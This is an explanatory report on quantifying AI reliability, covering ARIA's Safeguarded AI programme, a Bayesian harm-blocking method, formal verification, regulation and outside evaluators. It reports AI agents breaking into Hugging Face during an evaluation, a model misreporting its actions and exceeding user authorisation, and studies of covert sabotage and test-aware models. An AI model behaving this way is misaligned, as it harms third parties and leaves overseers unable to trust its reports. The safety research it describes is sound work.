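The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to find and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In April 2025, nine teams began work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

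Later that year ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for developing the gatekeeper's machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme ends in late 2027.

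ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results. ARIA wants the attacks because the specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use.

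The programme page gives no measured safety results so far. One of the earlier teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes as preparation for a guarantee. The new projects are easier to specify than the old ones because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs and the data it receives, which engineers can describe far more precisely than a hospital or an economy.

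### Letting a pessimistic theory block an action

The tank's guarantee relied on a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that keeps many theories of the world and blocks an action if any sufficiently credible theory predicts too much harm. The program doesn't know which theory is correct, and following the majority could mean rejecting the correct one. But as long as the correct theory is among those compared, the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate.

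A program that took every far-fetched theory seriously would block everything. Bengio and colleagues' program therefore updates its credence in each theory by Bayes' rule and ranks the theories from most to least credible. It keeps a theory if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those above it. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Credence | Predicted chance of harm |
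|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 0.5% |
| C | 2% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by credence, is 0.93%, so a program that blocked actions with an average above 1% would allow this one. Bengio and colleagues' program keeps theory C and blocks the action when α = 0.01, but drops theory C and allows the action when α = 0.05.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept, as long as

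α < δ × (the true theory's credence at the start)

The proof again uses a fair-bet argument. Misleading evidence can lower the program's credence in the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 1 in 20. This holds even when the observations depend on each other, for instance because the AI's own actions affect what it sees next.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the program's list, that the list is countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and that the true theory starts with a credence above zero. Nobody can check that starting credence, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough. With a million equally credible theories and 95% confidence, α must be below 1 in 20 million. A theory that is almost certainly false could then block an action.

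The limit also applies to each action separately, so the risk still builds up over many actions.

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The program had 1,024 possible theories of the payouts. With α close to 0, there were few explosions, but the program blocked almost every action and earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. With values in between, the method did about as well as the weighted average. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of the range.

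Applying this to a real AI agent would require calculating credences for theories rich enough to describe the world, and quickly finding the most pessimistic theory that is still credible. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate both the credences and this theory. They list the networks' errors as an open problem, partly because the agent might learn to exploit those errors.

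Defining harm is another difficulty. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the program keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory of actual harm classifies tampering as harmful.

### Fitting the world into a model

Sceptics doubt that anyone can model enough of the physical world for such guarantees to mean much. NASA engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They proved that the computer's design was free of certain errors, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating every software fault would therefore cut a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

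Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the laws of physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

Proofs about harm to people are the hardest to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

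Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to be useful. If biologists can say only that a sequence has at most a 5% chance of being dangerous, a proof based on their estimate can't guarantee a lower chance. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a model needn't predict what people will do if the verifier checks every action they might take. This could work for an operator with six buttons, but hardly for a customer who could act on a chatbot's advice in many different ways.

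They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand the world only well enough to find one way in, while a guarantee has to cover every way in. Their best reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. But tests and proofs depend on different assumptions. A test of the real tank could reveal a blocked vent that nobody had thought of, and a proof could rule out a sequence of events too rare to appear in any test.

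A backup can limit the damage when the model is wrong. Suppose the tank has a relief valve that opens at level 4 and works 999 times in 1,000 when the vent is blocked. The risk from blocked vents falls from 1 in 10,000 batches to 1 in 10 million, and the total risk is about 1.1 in a million. However, the valve will open unnecessarily in up to about 1 batch in 1,100.

For software, the main obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes, and AI is reducing it quickly. ARIA's call for proposals says that verifying 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* (UA.News) reports that the work took four weeks. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*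 (Tom's Hardware) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean and referred about 1% of the codebase to people for review.

The agents verified the compiled program that a processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler, only the description of the processor, which the agents also wrote. The proof covers parts of Signal's protocol, not the whole app. When DeepMind tried the method on older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and the proofs failed, which is good evidence that the specification was strict enough to rule out real flaws.

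The AI that writes the proofs doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects failed attempts, which only waste time. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models produced verified programs for only 27% of the tasks in Lean.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone has to decide what to prove. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Proofs about code also leave other routes open to attackers. ARIA cites an estimate that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people, such as by phishing, or on compromised suppliers.

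Formal guarantees look most achievable for narrow properties that engineers can define exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof could show that its software never accepts a match. The software would still accept a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

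## Whether such statements should be required before deployment

A regulator could refuse to let a company sell an AI system or a quantum computing service until the company has supported a reliability figure at a stated confidence level. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures would be grave or irreversible.
2. Users and bystanders can't check the system themselves.
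3. It is therefore unacceptable to find the faults through accidents.
4. Outsiders can audit a number with a confidence level and compare it with others, which they can't do with a general assurance.
5. So deployment should wait until the company has such a number.

### How well the premises hold

AI agents can already do serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* also points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), it can't take them back, and anyone can easily remove the safeguards.

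Harm from a quantum computer usually comes from somebody relying on a wrong answer. If it overstates how strongly a drug binds to a protein, a chemist may waste months on the wrong molecule, but laboratory tests and clinical trials come before any patient takes the drug. The first premise is stronger when a machine acts on the answer directly. *Quantum Artificial Intelligence for Mission-Critical Systems* (Sai and Buyya, 2025) surveys possible uses in defence, aerospace and energy management, where that could happen. The best-known danger of quantum computers, breaking today's encryption, comes from a machine that works correctly, so a reliability requirement wouldn't prevent it.

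The second premise is more true of bystanders than of users. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer for the agents that attacked it and had no chance to inspect them or decline the risk. Users can check some answers themselves, and a company that sells only answers they can check hardly needs a reliability figure.

The third premise holds only for failures that people can't recover from. A company can reverse a mistaken refund, and a chemist can repeat a calculation. But the public may tolerate fewer accidents than engineers expect. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged them several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor initial response probably contributed.

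The fourth premise is right about general assurances. In 2025 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible", according to METR, which reviewed the company's report. An auditor can't tell what evidence would contradict that rating, or whether another company's "low" is better or worse. But numbers can be compared only if they describe the same property under the same conditions. OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Quantum computing has the same problem, because a fidelity measured on one circuit is hard to compare with one measured on a competitor's machine running a different circuit.

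Even if all four premises hold, a check before deployment may come too late for AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, not while serving customers. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now wants safety work to cover models still in development, because earlier frameworks concentrated on finished ones. A quantum computer that nobody relies on yet poses no comparable danger, so checking before deployment makes more sense for quantum computing.

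### What aviation, industry and nuclear power require

Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent safe flight and landing, to about one per billion hours. This limit is based on the rule that nobody should expect such a failure during the working life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

IEC 61508, the standard for safety electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets one failure limit for systems that act on demand and another for those that work continuously. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a system meets each limit.

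| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

For a system that acts on demand, tests can realistically support SIL 1 to SIL 3, and sometimes SIL 4. For continuous operation, testing a hundred identical machines could support SIL 1 in about four months, but SIL 4 would take 340 years. Engineers therefore calculate hardware failure rates from data on the components. For software, they mostly follow the development methods that the standard recommends for each level, and nobody measures the resulting failure rate.

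Nuclear regulators set targets for whole plants as well as for shutdown systems. A common US benchmark is that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. No plant can run long enough to demonstrate this, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. These calculations can miss a lot. At least five power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Not all of them had to meet the US benchmark, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite all three accidents as examples of system failures, which often arise when parts that work as specified interact in ways nobody anticipated.

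The strictest figures in all three fields are therefore design targets supported by analysis. Aviation's safety record now supports its figure too, but that record accumulated after the aircraft were certified. Requiring AI developers to demonstrate one failure in a billion hours by testing would be stricter than anything aircraft makers face. Developers could not use analysis instead, because nobody understands AI models well enough to do it.

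Sai and Buyya suggest fitting quantum components into the existing system. Engineers would assign each one a safety integrity level (SIL) based on the hazard it guards against, compare the compiled circuit with a reference version, and include statistical bounds from repeated shots in the safety case. Because extra shots don't correct biased noise, the safety case would also need evidence about the noise.

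The choice of target is partly political. A limit of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the US rate, might seem reasonable for driverless cars, but Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thinks even a tenfold improvement is "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess says 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A hundredfold improvement would mean one death in 10 billion miles. Demonstrating that would take 30 billion miles without a death, or more than 140 years at 4 million miles a week, about the rate at which Waymo's taxis were driving in mid-2026.

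### Where AI rules use numbers

Current AI rules use numbers mainly to define which companies they cover and how large a disaster must be to count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to TensorFeed. Developers must publish a safety framework and, before deploying a model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI's compliance document defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The California law sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

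The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring such statements. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. But they may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", and they set the acceptable level themselves.

Company frameworks rely on judgement at the same point. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover legal requirements, and notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

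OpenAI's procedures include numerical targets for response times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could easily check these times, but they don't show how many breaches the monitors miss.

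OpenAI has also started writing safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only one kind of training, not deployment. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

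In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027 that could specify such a method.

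A regulator could derive the missing probability from an acceptable rate of disasters, as aviation did. Suppose a government will accept one AI disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage every 1,000 years, and ten companies build advanced AI. Each company may then cause one every 10,000 years. If each has ten separate ways to cause one, the limit for each way is one every 100,000 years. A company would need 300,000 years without a disaster to demonstrate this at 95% confidence, so the limit could only be a design target. It would still be useful because a company would have to explain which safeguards reduce the risk that far and how much each contributes.

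### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave no figure for the bar or for how far the model fell short.

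The decision shows that a company doesn't need a reliability statement to stop a release. The company compared two models instead, which takes far fewer tests than establishing a very low failure rate. If the old model misreported its actions in 30 of 1,000 independent tests and the new one in 60, the new one would almost certainly be worse. But a comparison can't show that either model is good enough. And if a company let each release fail 10% more often than the last, the failure rate would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

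Without a published limit, outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the same standard or an easier one.

### Who checks the figures

Someone independent needs to check the evidence behind a published limit. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators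 place resident examiners inside the largest banks.

The comparison is inexact because a bank doesn't choose its examiner. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it depends on the companies for access.

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, announced in November, are narrower. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

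| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; findings from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader study of monitoring is not yet final |
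| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

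None of the announced tasks is to verify a failure rate at a stated confidence level, but some could produce one. Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. If it drew 3,000 internal sessions at random and found no attempt, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 session in 1,000 contains an attempt that it would recognise. Up to 1,000 sessions in a million could still contain one. The evaluator would have to draw the sample itself, since a company could leave out unfavourable sessions.

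Evaluators also need enough time to read what they sample. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### How much reliability to demand

Some writers think AI should meet a higher standard than any earlier technology. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that societies adopt useful technologies, come to depend on them and suffer when they suddenly fail. Ireland relied on the potato until blight destroyed the crop. People will depend on AI for medicine, electricity and defence, and AI systems will depend on each other, so one fault could affect many services at once. A perfect record would be necessary but not sufficient, because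 it would cover only a tiny share of the situations AI will encounter.

The argument for caution about dependence is strong, but the standard is impossible to apply as it stands, because no system could pass if no record is sufficient and every possible way of failing must have a countermeasure. One reader of the essay makes the standard more practical by asking which constraints need many nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines). Another recommends a simple fallback that assumes everything else has failed, like the shaped concrete under some nuclear reactors that spreads out a molten core. With a fallback such as the ability to run hospitals for a week without AI, a society can tolerate less reliable AI.

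Engineers disagree about whether their methods would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a physicist who worked alongside the builders of missile guidance systems and a solar probe replies that those engineers knew exactly what each part should do and in what surroundings. They built models to predict how each part would behave, and ran tests to collect data for checking the models, not just to see whether the part passed.

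The physicist thinks this approach can't be applied directly to an AI that founds and runs a company, because nobody can specify in advance what it should do each day. But these methods exist because some systems have to work the first time. The solar probe's builders couldn't rehearse inside the sun's corona, and people may not get a second chance with AI that can take power irreversibly. The physicist therefore thinks AGI needs this kind of engineering, but admits not knowing how to do it.

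One commenter answers that engineers can specify what a system must not do and keep it out of states where that could happen. The refund limit works this way. The physicist replies that nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law" for a capable AI. Another commenter wants very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate per response against certain kinds of attack. The physicist compares this to a car that is reliable on a warm, dry indoor track.

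Both are right about different claims. A reliability figure measured on the indoor track is true, and useful to anyone who drives only there. It becomes dangerous when a company uses it to justify driving in the rain. A rule that companies must state the conditions of use with every figure would allow the first use and forbid the second. It would also prevent a company from deploying an AI to run a business with no limits on what the AI does, since nobody could describe the conditions.

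### Objections to requiring a number

A number can give false precision and make weak evidence look strong, as the risk estimates did before the Challenger disaster. A confidence level doesn't solve this, because it accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for errors in the assumptions. Verbal assurances have the same weakness, and it is harder to notice in them. When the assumptions matter more than the sample, as they do for AI models that can tell when they are being tested, a regulator should ask for several figures under different assumptions, and may have to conclude that none is good enough.

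A company can also improve its reliability figure without improving its system. It can define failure narrowly, train the model on questions like those in the test, or repeat the test in private until the system passes. Regulators could largely prevent this by making companies register the property and every test in advance, and by having an outside evaluator write new questions. That costs money, and the evaluator can't reuse the questions once the company has seen them.

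Delaying deployment may do more harm than the failures it prevents. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 55 more serious crashes than its taxis over the same distance. If a regulator had banned the service until test drives showed it was safe, and the passengers had travelled with human drivers instead, most of those crashes would have happened. According to one commenter with experience of large computer networks, each improvement in reliability beyond about three nines (99.9%) also costs far more money than the last, and means more lost features and slower changes.

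The best approach is to require strict reliability figures only where failures would be grave, and to count evidence from limited use. Altman says that slower progress "will be well worth this cost", but Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI, wins". If only the careful companies wait, their competitors gain customers and influence. Transformer reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in December 2025 without publishing any safety tests. That release is a reason to make a requirement binding on everyone, preferably across borders, though it also shows how hard that would be.

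Some harms would never count as failures. Altman worries that one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else, and an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would serve this purpose best. Bloomfield and Rushby add that AI can damage people's relationships and wellbeing, which is hard to measure per demand. A regulator with a good number for one kind of harm might pay less attention to these harms, but it could also have other rules. Aircraft, for example, have to meet noise limits as well as limits on catastrophic failures.

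### Other ways to limit the risk

Limiting how a system is used reduces the harm a failure can do, and therefore how reliable the system needs to be. A $50 cap on refunds limits the loss from each mistake, whether the chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations or once in ten. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach for AI. They would surround an unreliable model with simpler systems that engineers can assure by ordinary methods, and rely on the model itself as little as possible. The equivalent for a quantum computer is to use it only where somebody can check the answer or confirm it in a laboratory before acting on it. However, much of AI's commercial value comes from removing such limits.

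Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to find the right level of safety without a regulator choosing one. It works best for harms that are frequent, easy to trace and smaller than the company's assets. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. Liability also applies only after the harm is done, so California's lawsuit may affect how OpenAI treats its next model, but it can't undo the attack on Hugging Face.

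Compulsory insurance would help with losses that are too large for one company but not for an insurer. The insurer would need a reliability figure to set the premium. Covering a $1 billion loss costs at least $100,000 a year if its annual probability is 1 in 10,000, and at least $10 million if it is 1 in 100. An insurer that can't tell these two risks apart will overcharge careful companies or undercharge careless ones.

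Qualitative assurance cases suit systems for which nobody can justify a numerical reliability claim. They state the argument and its assumptions, so a reviewer can reject a bad step. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, using an unredacted copy of the report and other internal material. But two competent reviewers can read the same case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with no agreed limit to settle the matter. An assurance case and a numerical claim work better together, because the case explains why the assumptions hold and the number shows how much risk remains if they do.

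### Raising the claim in stages

Staged release uses early customers' experience as evidence of how a system will perform for later customers. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to write fake news. It released models at 8%, then about a quarter, then half of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). By August, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. But each stage was a different model, so finding no misuse of a smaller one was only indirect evidence about the next. To support a reliability figure, a company should keep the system the same and increase the number of users.

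Suppose the billing chatbot has passed 3,000 test conversations without a failure, and the company then doubles the total number of conversations at each stage of the release. An evaluator reviews every conversation, and the release stops at the first failure.

| Stage | New conversations | Total without a failure | Failure rate at 95% confidence, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
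| 1 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 5 | 48,000 | 96,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 million | 3.1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 | 1.6 billion | 3.1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The company makes a new claim at every stage, but the chance that any of them is false is still at most 5%. If the chatbot really fails once in 10,000 conversations, the company's first false claim would come after 48,000 conversations without a failure. Only 0.8% of such chatbots would get that far, and the company can't make a later false claim without making that one first. The 5% limit doesn't hold if the company carries on after a failure. It would then need a sequential test like the betting score, planned from the start.

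The growth rate determines how many customers are at risk. If the true failure rate is as high as the last claim allows and reviewers check the results only at the end of each stage, doubling the total leads to an average of about three failures in the next stage, while multiplying it by ten leads to about 27. But with tenfold growth, the company reaches 1 in a billion after six stages instead of 20, or 12 weeks instead of 40 if each stage takes two weeks.

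In practice, progress would be slower. Nobody can read 1.6 billion conversations, so automatic monitors would have to find the failures. Early customers may not resemble later ones, and under the strict view of fixes, the company has to start over after any change to the model.

A company can tolerate three mistaken refunds but not three catastrophes. If a failure would be irreversible, a company relying only on a clean record can barely expand deployment at each stage. To keep the chance of a failure in the next stage below 1%, it can make that stage only 1/300 as long as the record so far. Doubling the record would take about 208 such stages, and their small risks would add up.

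Bloomfield and Rushby's approach allows use to expand faster because it combines a failure-free record with confidence gained from analyzing the design. If that analysis makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after any period without a failure they can expect ten times as long again without one. A test of 10,000 hours, a little over a year on one machine, would support 100,000 hours of use in the first year, or about 11 machines running continuously. As long as nothing fails, use could grow to a million hours in the second year and a billion in the fifth, or about 114,000 machines.

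Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, objects that the first users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable.

The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which may not hold for an AI that gains new powers as its use spreads. The physicist compares this problem to the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs with one tenth and then two tenths of the yield wouldn't show that the full-size bomb was safe. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in a thousand offices may never have had the chance to do anything irreversible there.
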